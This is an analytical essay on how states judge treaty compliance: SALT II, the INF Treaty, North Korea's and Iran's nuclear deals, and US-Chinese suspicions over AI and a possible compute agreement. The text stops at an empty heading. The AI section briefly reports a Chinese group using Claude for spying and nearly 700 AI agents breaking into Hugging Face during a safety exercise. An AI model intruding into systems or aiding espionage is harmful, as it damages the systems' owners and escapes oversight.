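Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted to announce that the United States would no longer comply with SALT II. He said any military steps should be reversible in case the Soviets returned to compliance, but he opposed replacing the treaty with another set of interim limits. Kenneth Adelman, who headed the arms control agency, did want a replacement. He called SALT II "fatally flawed" and warned that the longer the administration kept to it, the more it became "the Reagan treaty and less the Carter treaty". He also said the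 government would lose its credibility if it accused the Soviets and then did nothing. Reagan thought it hypocritical to stay in a treaty the other side was violating, but could not see the point of saving two worn-out submarines.

John Whitehead, speaking for the State Department, argued for keeping the limits. He said the Soviets had observed the numerical ceilings, though Adelman thought they were slightly over one. Whitehead argued that breaking the ceilings would give the Soviets an excuse to ignore them all, and that an extra 100 warheads would add little to the 7,000 the United States already had. The State Department preferred responses that matched the violations and broke no limit, such as speeding up work on decoys and manoeuvring warheads, which would help American missiles get past a Soviet defence if the radar really was part of one. Treasury Secretary James Baker said most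 of the other options were merely symbolic.

On 27 May Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits. Reagan (1986), in *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, cited the SS-25, the coded telemetry and the radar. He also complained that SALT II allowed each side 820 land-based launchers with multiple warheads when neither had more than about 600 at the signing, and that it did not limit warheads directly. These last two criticisms were reasonable, but they did not depend on whether the Soviet Union had complied.

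The United States scrapped the two submarines anyway, so it did not exceed the limits until that November, when it equipped its 131st B-52 bomber with cruise missiles. Reagan promised not to deploy more long-range launchers and bombers, or more ballistic missile warheads, than the Soviet Union. The open arms race that Whitehead feared did not happen. The Soviet government said it would keep to the limits for the time being, and both sides were by then negotiating much deeper cuts.

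### The end of the INF Treaty

In December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, nuclear or not. Sceptics repeated the earlier objections. Reason's *Trust But Verify* argued that mobile missiles are so hard to find that nobody could be sure the Soviets had given them up. The treaty dealt with part of this problem through on-site inspections, which lasted until 2001. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles.

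In July 2014 the Obama administration reported that Russia had violated the INF Treaty by testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a prohibited range. American officials later identified the missile as the 9M729 and said that Russia had begun to deploy it. They said Russia had tested it to a long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and to a shorter range from a mobile launcher. Together, they said, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile that could fly further than 500 kilometres. Russia put the range at 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it showed foreign officers the launcher but did not demonstrate a flight. America's NATO allies accepted the American finding, but the public has seen little of the intelligence behind it.

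Russia also accused the United States of violations. The most serious charge concerned the launchers at American missile defence sites in Romania and Poland, which resemble those that fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships. The United States replied that the sites lacked the software and equipment to fire Tomahawks. Two weeks after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a land-based launcher of the same family. The test made Russia's worry about the hardware look more reasonable, but it did not show that the European sites had ever held Tomahawks.

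President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. In December his government gave Russia sixty days to return to compliance by destroying the missiles and their launchers. Russia refused, the United States gave formal notice in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

Both governments had found the treaty inconvenient for some time. Vladimir Putin complained in 2007 that other countries were free to build missiles that Russia could not have. In 2011, three years before the American finding, John Bolton co-wrote an article proposing that the United States leave unless countries such as China joined. He was Trump's national security adviser when Trump decided to withdraw, and Trump also mentioned China's missiles. Krepon compares the case with Krasnoyarsk and guesses that the Russian General Staff wanted to recover what Gorbachev had given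 away, though he calls the comparison speculative. He adds that the American withdrawal let both militaries pursue weapons they had lost in 1987.

Supporters of withdrawal argued that the treaty by then bound only the United States. Critics replied that withdrawal rewarded Russia, which could now deploy openly. Putin offered a moratorium and, in 2020, mutual inspections, but Russia had already deployed the 9M729, and NATO saw little value in a freeze that would leave it in place. Early in 2022, a few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States offered to let Russia confirm that the sites in Romania and Poland held no Tomahawks, in return for similar access to two Russian bases.

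In April 2024 the United States sent a launcher for missiles in the formerly banned range to an exercise in the Philippines and left it there. That July the United States and Germany announced that deployments in Germany would begin in 2026. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and in August 2025 it said it no longer felt bound by its moratorium. That December Belarus announced that Oreshnik missiles had arrived on its territory. Podvig, in *Russian Nuclear Forces*, saw reasons to doubt this, although Russia released footage of the missiles in Belarus a few days later.

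### When a true charge serves another purpose

An opponent of a treaty may be right about a violation and still be using it to pursue a goal he already had. The Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation no matter who denounced it. A few tests help to determine whether it was also the reason someone wanted to leave SALT II.

The most useful test is whether the critic named a remedy that would satisfy him and accepted it when it came. The American government did both on Krasnoyarsk. The decision of May 1986 does much worse. Under Reagan's three criteria, repeated in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, the Soviets had to correct their noncompliance, stop building up their forces and negotiate seriously. They could have corrected every violation and still failed on the build-up, much of which SALT II allowed. Reagan also called the SS-25 violation "irreversible",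 so it is not clear what would have corrected it. In 2018 Trump's government named a remedy for the 9M729, but destroying the missile would not have addressed its concern about China.

It also helps to know what critics thought before there was evidence of a violation. Bolton's article and the campaign against SALT II both came too early for a violation to have been the original reason. But this test can be unfair to people who opposed SALT II because they expected cheating, since they would naturally cite it when they found it.

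A response that fits the violation is better evidence that the violation motivated it. The best-proven Soviet violation was the radar, which breached the ABM Treaty, but Reagan stayed in that treaty and dropped the SALT II limits instead. The State Department's option of decoys and manoeuvring warheads would have countered the radar directly. In December 1985 the Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance* gave Reagan two options: let the whole agreement lapse, or respond to violations in proportion and keep the rest. Someone mainly worried about the violations would have had reason to try the proportionate response first.

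How a critic treats contrary evidence is also informative. When pollen was found in the yellow rain, officials said it was part of the weapon. That may have been an honest mistake, but anyone who can explain away every unwelcome finding like this would be hard to reassure about any treaty.

None of these tests is decisive. A critic who sincerely believes the other side is cheating may propose no remedy because he trusts none, and an insincere critic can demand one he knows the other side will refuse. The tests can also give different results for people in the same government. In March 1986 Weinberger wanted neither SALT II nor an interim substitute. Reagan also disliked SALT II, and had said so well before he read the noncompliance reports. But in 1987 he signed the INF Treaty with the Soviet Union, which he was still accusing of violations, after it agreed to inspections on its own soil.

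## North Korea and Iran: agreements abandoned on suspicion

After the United States dropped the SALT II limits, the Soviet Union did not begin the build-up that the State Department feared. Two later cases ended worse. In 2002 the United States stopped carrying out its nuclear agreement with North Korea because it had concluded that North Korea was secretly enriching uranium, and four years later North Korea tested a nuclear bomb. In 2018 the United States left a nuclear agreement with Iran, citing among other things Iran's lies about its past weapons work. By June 2025 Iran had enough near-weapons-grade uranium for about ten bombs. The American decisions may have helped cause the nuclear advances that American officials feared, or both states may already have been working toward them.

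Neither agreement was a treaty, so a state that violated one broke only a political promise. But North Korea and Iran both belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which forbade them to acquire nuclear weapons and required them to declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. Hiding such material therefore violated the NPT, whatever the two agreements allowed.

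### What the Agreed Framework required

A bomb needs either plutonium, which forms in a reactor's fuel, or highly enriched uranium. North Korea began with plutonium. It had a small reactor at Yongbyon, two larger ones under construction, and a plant for reprocessing (extracting plutonium from used fuel). In 1992 IAEA inspectors found signs that it had extracted more plutonium than it admitted, and the dispute that followed nearly led to war in 1994.

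The Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994 ended that crisis. Under the text in NTI's *US-DPRK Agreed Framework / Six-Party Talks* (1994), North Korea had to freeze its reactors and related plants within a month, let the IAEA monitor the freeze, leave its used fuel unprocessed and stay in the NPT. The United States had to arrange for two light-water reactors, a type less convenient for making bombs, by a target date of 2003, and supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was ready. It also promised formal assurances that it would not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against North Korea.

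The deal left North Korea's hardest steps for last. North Korea did not have to let the IAEA check its past plutonium production until a significant part of the reactor project was complete, and it could keep the frozen plants until the end. The American side was also slow. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang* reports that the international consortium carrying out the deal had delivered the oil late two years in a row. Workers did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002, according to NTI's *Geumho-Jigu Light Water Reactor Site*.

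The Framework does not mention uranium enrichment. It only commits North Korea to "consistently take steps" to implement a 1992 declaration in which the two Koreas renounced enrichment and reprocessing plants.

### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In August 1998 the American press reported that North Korea was digging an enormous underground complex at Kumchang-ri, north-west of Yongbyon. According to FAS's *Kumchangni*, the site looked nuclear because it had a high-voltage line, an artificial lake, a large guard force and a cavern big enough for a 200-megawatt reactor. An opposition politician in Seoul claimed that it would eventually yield enough plutonium for eight to ten bombs a year. Quinones, a former State Department desk officer for North Korea, was doubtful. In *North Korea’s Underground Construction*, he argued that American intelligence officials had leaked the story to influence policy.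 He said that North Korea put many things underground, and that the United States should ask to see the site before drawing conclusions.

According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, North Korea said it used the site to store food and at first asked for $300 million to let anyone in. It dropped the demand in March 1999. That year the United States gave it 600,000 tons of food, worth about $300 million, and helped it grow potatoes. American officials insisted the food was purely humanitarian.

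Fourteen American experts visited the site in May. They chose their own route and pace, and measured and filmed every underground area of the main complex, according to the State Department report in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). They found mostly bare rock tunnels and no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The U.S. government concluded that the site held no reactor or reprocessing plant and was poorly suited to either, although North Korea could convert it with substantial modifications. A second team found the tunnels still empty and unfinished in May 2000, according to the U.S. State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

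The visits gave President Clinton's government the clean inspection it most needed. Congress had threatened to cut off money for the Framework and had attached security conditions to the funding, and the inspection helped the government meet them. It did much less to change the critics' minds. Some pointed to satellite pictures of extra vehicles and people at the site before the visit and suspected that North Korea had moved equipment out. The State Department answered that work at the site had not reached the stage of installing equipment.

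Other critics raised uranium enrichment instead. Nine House Republicans published the North Korea Advisory Group's *Report to The Speaker* (1999) that November, five months after the verdict on Kumchang-ri. They claimed "significant evidence" of undeclared weapons work, including efforts to acquire enrichment technology, and they turned out to be right at least about enrichment. They also noted that North Korea was thought to have some 8,000 underground structures, so finding one complex empty was only modestly reassuring.

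Wendy Sherman, the State Department official in charge of North Korea policy, instead called for a standing way to deal with such suspicions in the House Committee on International Relations' *North Korea* (2000), because getting into a single site had taken months of bargaining. She also said she had no doubt that North Korea would have reopened Yongbyon if the United States had abandoned the Framework in 1998.

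### The enrichment charge of October 2002

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, while bombs usually need about 90 per cent. Enrichment takes hundreds or thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges, which fit in an ordinary-looking building and emit little that a satellite can detect.

In early October 2002 James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, told officials in Pyongyang that the United States knew North Korea had a secret enrichment programme. The Americans believed that Kang Sok Ju, who had signed the Agreed Framework for North Korea, admitted it in reply. North Korea later said that he had only claimed a right to nuclear weapons. In November the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a plant that could enrich enough uranium for two or more bombs a year, perhaps by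 the middle of the decade. That month the consortium, at American urging, decided to stop fuel oil shipments to North Korea from December.

North Korea retaliated in December by announcing that it would restart its reactor, removing the IAEA's seals and cameras from Yongbyon and expelling the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it declared that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served nearly all of the required notice period when it threatened to leave in 1993.

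A year later, North Korea showed Yongbyon to a group of American visitors that included Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory. The reactor was running, and 8,000 used fuel rods were no longer in storage, according to Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*. The House Republicans had estimated that the rods held enough plutonium for four or five bombs. On 9 October 2006, North Korea tested a plutonium device with a yield of about a kiloton or less. Chinese specialists quoted in Nautilus Institute's *Report on North Korean Nuclear Program* thought this was respectable for a first attempt if the designers had aimed for four kilotons.

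### How good the charge was

The charge was right in substance. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, wrote in 2006 that A. Q. Khan, who had run Pakistan's enrichment programme, had sent North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges. In 2003 the authorities intercepted a shipment of German aluminium tubes, bound for North Korea, that were the right size for centrifuge casings. North Korea acknowledged enrichment in 2009 and showed Hecker an enrichment plant in 2010. He had expected a few small groups of centrifuges but saw more than a thousand, "all neatly aligned and plumbed", according to Deccan Herald. North Korea said the plant made reactor fuel. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* reports that American officials thought the country probably had other enrichment plants.

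It is unclear how far the work had got by 2002. North Korea could use two dozen centrifuges as models, but it would need far more to make a bomb. The journalist Selig Harrison argued in 2005 that the American government had presented a worst case as established fact. In 2007 an American intelligence official told the Senate that the agencies had high confidence that North Korea had been acquiring equipment in 2002, but only moderate confidence that the effort had continued. The 2010 plant does not settle the question, because North Korea seems to have fitted it out only after April 2009, though such quick work suggests practice somewhere else. Some analysts suspect a building at Kangson, near Pyongyang, which dates from about 2002. If they are right, the CIA's forecast may have been closer to the truth than its critics thought.

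Even on the CIA's forecast, though, the first uranium bombs were some years away, while the plutonium was already in storage under seal. Stopping the oil removed one of North Korea's main reasons to leave it there. Hecker reports in *An Update on North Korean Nuclear Developments* that a vice foreign minister told the visitors that the American actions of November 2002 had persuaded his government that the Framework was no longer in its interest. The minister had a motive to blame the Americans, but the order of events and Sherman's prediction two years earlier both support his account.

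President Bush's government was in a difficult position, because continuing to send oil to North Korea would have rewarded its cheating. But the government could have pressed North Korea about uranium while keeping the plutonium freeze for as long as possible.

### The Iran agreement and the archive

Iran had hidden an enrichment plant at Natanz until dissidents exposed it in 2002. In July 2015 it agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme, and many sanctions were lifted in return. For fifteen years Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 202.8 kilograms of it. For ten years it would enrich with only about 5,000 old centrifuges, all at Natanz. It also removed the core of a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium. IAEA inspectors watched the enrichment plants continuously and could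 follow the supply of centrifuge parts and uranium ore for decades. If Iran refused them entry to a suspicious site, the dispute had to be resolved within 24 days. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to make material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits between January 2016, when they took effect, and the American exit. Iran twice went less than a tonne over the ceiling on heavy water, which certain reactors use. President Trump called this a violation, but his State Department certified Iranian compliance to Congress twice in 2017.

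On 30 April 2018 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, unveiled an archive that Israeli agents had taken from a Tehran warehouse three months earlier. The papers described a programme to design and build five nuclear warheads, which Iran had halted in 2003. They contained much new detail and showed that Iran's denials were false. But the IAEA had already concluded in 2015 that Iran ran an organised weapons effort until 2003 and did some further work until 2009. None of the published papers showed a breach of the 2015 limits. That evening the White House said that Iran "has" a secret weapons programme. It later changed the word to "had" and blamed a clerical error.

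The archive did bear on Iran's conduct after 2015, though more narrowly. A state that had given up the bomb for good had little reason to store the plans so carefully. IAEA inspectors also followed up the Israeli information and found traces of undeclared uranium at several sites. Iran failed for years to explain these traces, which were apparently left over from the old programme, and this violated its duties under the NPT.

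### The American exit and Iran's steps

Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear agreement on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran stayed within the uranium limits for another year while it pressed European governments to make up for its losses. In July 2019 it exceeded the limit on its uranium stock and then the limit on enrichment, and that November it resumed enrichment at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain. Iran maintained that the agreement allowed it to stop complying if sanctions returned. Its uranium stock grew, as IAEA reports show.

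| | Highest enrichment | Total enriched uranium | Of which at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit from 2016 | 3.67% | 203 kg | – |
| May 2019 | 3.67% | 174 kg | – |
| November 2020 | 4.5% | 2,443 kg | – |
| November 2021 | 60% | 2,490 kg | 18 kg |
| November 2023 | 60% | 4,487 kg | 128 kg |
| November 2024 | 60% | 6,604 kg | 182 kg |
| June 2025 | 60% | 9,875 kg | 441 kg |

The sanctions do not explain every step Iran took. It began enriching uranium to 20 per cent in January 2021, weeks after the assassination of its leading nuclear weapons scientist, and to 60 per cent that April, days after sabotage at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel for both attacks. In early 2021 it stopped applying the agreement's extra inspection rules, though inspectors kept visiting the plants. The Biden administration tried to restore the agreement in 2021 and 2022, but the talks failed. Iran sharply increased its output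 of uranium enriched to 60 per cent after the IAEA's board censured it in November 2024.

### Strikes, sanctions and missing uranium

In March 2025 American intelligence still judged that Iran was not building a weapon. On 12 June the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. According to TRT World's *IAEA*, Iranian officials accused the IAEA of giving Israel a justification for its attack.

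Inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily before the attacks, but afterwards the IAEA could no longer account for Iran's uranium stock. On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany began the process that restored UN sanctions a month later. They acted because Iran had not entered direct talks with the United States, resumed full cooperation or clarified what had happened to its uranium, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. In Cairo in early September, Iran had agreed to new inspection procedures. It stopped applying the procedures once the sanctions returned and formally ended the arrangement on 20 November, according to the IAEA report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

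A second, larger war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The worst fighting ended in April. In June the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, announced that inspectors would visit the enrichment plants under an interim deal between the United States and Iran, according to India TV News' *Iran nuclear sites to face UN checks soon?* (2026). The inspectors did not get in. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* notes. By mid-November negotiations were making no progress, and the only major facility inspectors had recently seen was the Bushehr power station.

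On 13 November Grossi reported that he could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, though this is not evidence that it had. He also said he had seen no sign of Iran rebuilding the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. But nobody outside Iran can say where the 441 kilograms are. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the State Department has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran replied that the reward could turn inspectors into spies.

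Iran's conditions for readmitting inspectors have also hardened. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn attacks on the sites, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Earlier that month the Assembly of Experts, which chooses the supreme leader, had asked the government to study leaving the NPT, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026) reports. Those who want to leave can point to North Korea, which left the treaty, built bombs and has not had its nuclear sites attacked. Parliament says it can pass the necessary law quickly if the leadership decides to leave, but Iran was still a member at the end of November.

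### Were they cheating anyway?

Another interpretation is that the American withdrawals only revealed what both governments were already doing. North Korea was buying enrichment equipment by the late 1990s, while it was still receiving fuel oil. Iran kept its weapons plans, hid old uranium and built plants that inspectors learned about late. It declared one of these plants, at Isfahan, only on 12 June 2025, the day before the Israeli attack. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile* that no inspector has ever seen inside it. Iran could also have waited for the limits to expire and then expanded its program without needing permission.

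This argument has considerable merit, since both states were at least hedging, which means keeping the ability to make a bomb without necessarily deciding to make one. But hedging does not explain the timing. IAEA inspectors monitored the plutonium freeze at Yongbyon for eight years, and North Korea ended it within weeks of its oil shipments stopping. Iran's stock of enriched uranium was still below the limit a year after Trump withdrew from the deal. A government racing for a bomb would be unlikely to enrich to 60 per cent in front of inspectors, as Iran did. Doing so looks more like an attempt to pressure the other side, though it still brought Iran closer to a bomb.

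Abandoning the agreement with North Korea probably led the country to build a bomb several years earlier, though it might well have built one anyway. Abandoning the Iran agreement probably had a larger effect, because its limits were working and Iran did not yet have the stock of highly enriched uranium that now causes concern.

### The accusers' reasons

Officials in Washington clearly believed that North Korea was cheating before they decided to stop the oil shipments in 2002. The intelligence that arrived that summer also seems to have changed some plans, because Kelly had been preparing to offer North Korea a broader deal until then. Others had wanted to end the Framework for years. John Bolton, then an under secretary of state and later an advocate of leaving the INF Treaty, wrote afterwards that the intelligence was the hammer he had been looking for to shatter the Framework. The charge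 was true, but Bolton used it to justify ending an agreement he already opposed, whereas it was more likely to have been Kelly's actual motive.

In February 2007, four months after North Korea's nuclear test, the United States agreed to send fuel oil again in return for a shutdown at Yongbyon, although North Korea had not given up enrichment. If the United States could accept that bargain then, it could probably have accepted it in 2002, when North Korea had less plutonium.

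The archive came too late to explain the exit from the Iran agreement. Trump had promised during his 2016 campaign to dismantle the deal, and on 12 January 2018, before the Israeli agents had taken the papers, he threatened to leave unless the Europeans helped him change it. He gave other reasons, such as the deal's expiry dates and Iran's missiles, and these would have been enough for him. The IAEA's findings of compliance did not change his mind. Better compliance would not have satisfied his government either, since two weeks after the exit it demanded that Iran stop enriching altogether and pull its forces out of Syria. The archive was a justification by the tests applied to SALT II. Trump may well have believed that Iran would cheat one day, but that is different from believing that it was already cheating.

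### What the accused believed

North Korea and Iran had suspicions of their own, mainly that the United States would not deliver what it had promised and might attack. North Korea had some reason to doubt delivery in the late 1990s, when the promised reactors were already behind schedule. But it had wanted a bomb since the 1980s, and that alone may have led it to seek centrifuges. No private record of its leaders' thinking is public. In October 2000 the United States and North Korea declared that neither had hostile intent towards the other. The following year, according to the CIA, North Korea sought centrifuge materials in large quantities. That counts against fear as the main motive, although the declaration offered little reassurance because it came a few months before a change of US president.

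Iran's case is easier to judge because its main grievance was public. Trump had announced that the United States would stop complying, so Iran did not have to rely on suspicion, and it breached the uranium limits after the announcement. It is less clear whether resolving that grievance would have changed Iran's conduct. When Biden offered to return to the agreement, Iran asked for a guarantee that the next president would not leave again, which he could not give. It also wanted the IAEA to close its inquiry into the undeclared uranium, which it would not have needed if American promises were its only concern.

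## What American and Chinese actors believe about each other's AI programmes

No treaty limits AI compute yet, but some Americans believe that China would cheat on one. Others suspect that China is already racing in secret to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as people can. Either belief could stop the United States from signing an agreement. Chinese officials mostly complain that the United States is trying to hold China back.

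### The case against any agreement

In July 2026, Michaela Dodge, a scholar at an American defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several chip companies, made the fullest case against an agreement in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026). They start from politics, arguing that the United States and China want different world orders and that AI gives a state more power to shape the one it wants. They conclude that China will join an agreement only if it expects to come out ahead.

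They think a treaty that slowed everyone down would help China catch up, since it is behind in AI models and in the hardware to run them. They also think China could cheat more easily, because American courts and regulators would enforce the treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore it.

They think inspections would not solve this because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon that inspectors can count. The same model can write a legal brief and help with an online fraud, and an inspector would see no difference between the two uses. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and expertise, and to develop its own AI as fast as possible.

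The argument about law is the strongest part of this case because it doesn't depend on knowing what Chinese leaders intend. An American company that secretly trained a forbidden model would have to worry about prosecutors, journalists and its own staff, while a Chinese company doing so on the party's orders would have much less to fear at home. The Soviet germ-weapons programme is a good precedent, since it employed tens of thousands of people in violation of a treaty that the United States was keeping. An American president could therefore reasonably suspect China more than China suspects the United States, even without evidence of a plan to cheat.

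The claim that Beijing "intends to cheat" is much weaker. Dodge and Hochberg cite no Chinese document or official to support it. They rely instead on China's record with trade agreements and its interest in regulating AI. But a country that is behind has reason to want limits on the leader whether or not it intends to comply with them. Dodge and Hochberg also treat Soviet compliance as uniformly poor, although the State Department thought in 1986 that the Soviets were keeping to SALT II's numerical ceilings.

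Their view of inspections also fits awkwardly with their remedy. If the United States can track chips well enough to keep them out of China, it should be able to track many of them under a treaty, and if smugglers can defeat the tracking, they can defeat export controls too. The two tasks are not quite the same, because export controls work through a few companies in friendly countries, while a treaty would also have to cover the chips that China makes itself. (A note at the end of the article says that Claude, an American AI model, largely wrote the section that contains the main passage on inspections.)

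### What American officials say

American officials mostly talk about theft and competition. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to get AGI first. In spring 2026 the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In April a House committee held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge".

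In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks with China, said that any AI-based attack comes from foreign models, which he called predominantly Chinese. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, quotes him and also President Trump, who told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI.)

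Bessent's claim is false as stated. Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe a 2025 spying campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude, an American model. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise.

Trump's remark also matters for the theory of suspicion, because someone who thinks the winner of the race wins everything would rather be ahead than share a limit, even with a rival that keeps its word. If Trump means the remark literally, his preferences fit the prisoner's dilemma, and even proof that China would comply would not persuade him to accept a cap.

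Some American legislators want limits on AI regardless. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that after Meta's chief AI officer warned in November that people could lose control of AI, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence.

### The military complex near Beijing

The most specific claim about a secret Chinese project is that Beijing Military City, a complex of about 1,500 acres in the south-west of the capital, might hide an enormous data centre. Joe Webster suggests this in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*. He is a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, but was giving his personal opinion. The Financial Times had already reported on the complex's size and on signs of underground construction.

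He argues that a military site explains the heavy security, has room for a very large data centre, and lies near a lake that could cool the machines and partly mask their heat. Developers also prefer to train a large model in one place, because the chips must constantly exchange data and distance slows the exchange.

All this shows only that the site would be suitable. Webster writes that his review, which he calls preliminary and non-specialist, found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there. He adds that China would try to conceal any evidence of such a programme. That is true, but the US Air Force gave the same explanation for failing to find Soviet missiles in 1961. Tunnels at Kumchang-ri in North Korea looked like a reactor site until American visitors found them empty. Webster's guess might still be right, and he labels it a guess.

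### Whether China is racing for AGI

The broader belief that China is racing for AGI is also disputed. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI and want to use AI in manufacturing, health care, research and government services (Chan, 2026). He said Chinese companies concentrate on making models cheaper and putting them to practical use.

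Spending partly supports him. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. The American companies Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend about $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chan says the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything depended on computing power and a race to AGI.

Matthew Johnson, writing for the Jamestown Foundation (2025), argues instead that AGI has been central to Chinese strategy from the outset. His evidence is that the Chinese government's 2017 plan for AI includes theory and mathematical models for general AI. Chan cites the same plan as evidence that China wants applications. A national plan can include both general AI and applications, so it is weak evidence of which has priority.

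The two aims may also overlap. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a programme to spread AI through the city's industry, commerce and daily life. The programme's planners hope that contact with the real world will make the AI more intelligent until it becomes AGI. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a Georgetown analyst who used to oversee the CIA's study of published Chinese science sees promise in China's strategies. If he is right, China could be pursuing AGI through applications, and Chan's distinction is too sharp. But CSET says China publicly claims to be working towards AGI, so the Wuhan programme is not evidence of a secret race.

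Chan says that China concentrates on applications partly because its companies lack chips and capital. China might therefore change course once it has more of both. His testimony is good evidence about current policy, but much weaker evidence about what China would do with as many chips as the United States. The Chinese military is also thinking about AGI. In January 2025 its newspaper published Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, an article on how AGI could change war.

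Haydn Belfield, a British AI policy researcher, compared such beliefs with the missile gap in his 2022 essay *Are you really in a race?* He described two men who thought they were in a close race when their rival was far behind. Leo Szilard pressed for an American atomic bomb because he feared a German one, and Daniel Ellsberg worked on nuclear war plans while believing that the Soviets were ahead in missiles. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warns that talk of a race with China to AGI could help start one.

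The missile gap is a better comparison for American beliefs about China's aims than for beliefs about its abilities. Chinese AI models are public, anyone can test them, and Chan puts them only several months or more behind the best American ones. Americans who consider China a serious competitor are therefore not repeating the missile-gap mistake, though they may be if they infer from that competition that China has a hidden AGI project.

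Some evidence suggests that American precautions have sped up China's effort to build its own chip industry. Chan says that American restrictions on chips and chipmaking tools, first under Trump and then under Biden, pushed Chinese leaders to try to make almost everything at home, an effort he compares with the Manhattan Project. China had already wanted its own chip industry long before the restrictions, and in 2014 it planned to lead the world by 2030.

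### Smuggled chips, rented chips and copied models

The evidence that Chinese companies get around American chip controls is much better than the evidence for a secret project. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading the manufacturers Dell and Supermicro about where servers with restricted Nvidia chips were going. Dodge and Hochberg also cite a Reuters review of more than fifty public tender documents, in which at least eleven Chinese entities sought to rent restricted chips through cloud services.

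Chan lists smuggling, more efficient models and computing power abroad among the likely reasons why Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones. He also mentions distillation, which is training a model on a better model's answers. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has accused several Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale, and OpenAI and Google have described similar campaigns through networks of disguised accounts. Chan takes the charge seriously but does not think that distillation fully explains Chinese progress, because Chinese researchers have also published real innovations. The accusers compete with cheap Chinese models, so they have a commercial interest in the charge, though it may still be true.

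On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its chip export rules again. American chips now need a licence to go to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless an American company is using them, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The aim was to stop Chinese firms from using foreign data centres to access chips they could not buy.

None of this shows that China would break a treaty. Smugglers break the export laws of other countries, which China never agreed to and openly opposes. A company that rents chips abroad may not be breaking any law. Smuggling matters for a compute agreement mainly because it shows that authorities can lose track of chips, which would make any later promise harder to check. It would be evidence of bad faith if the Chinese government had promised to stop it and then helped the smugglers.

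### What Chinese officials suspect

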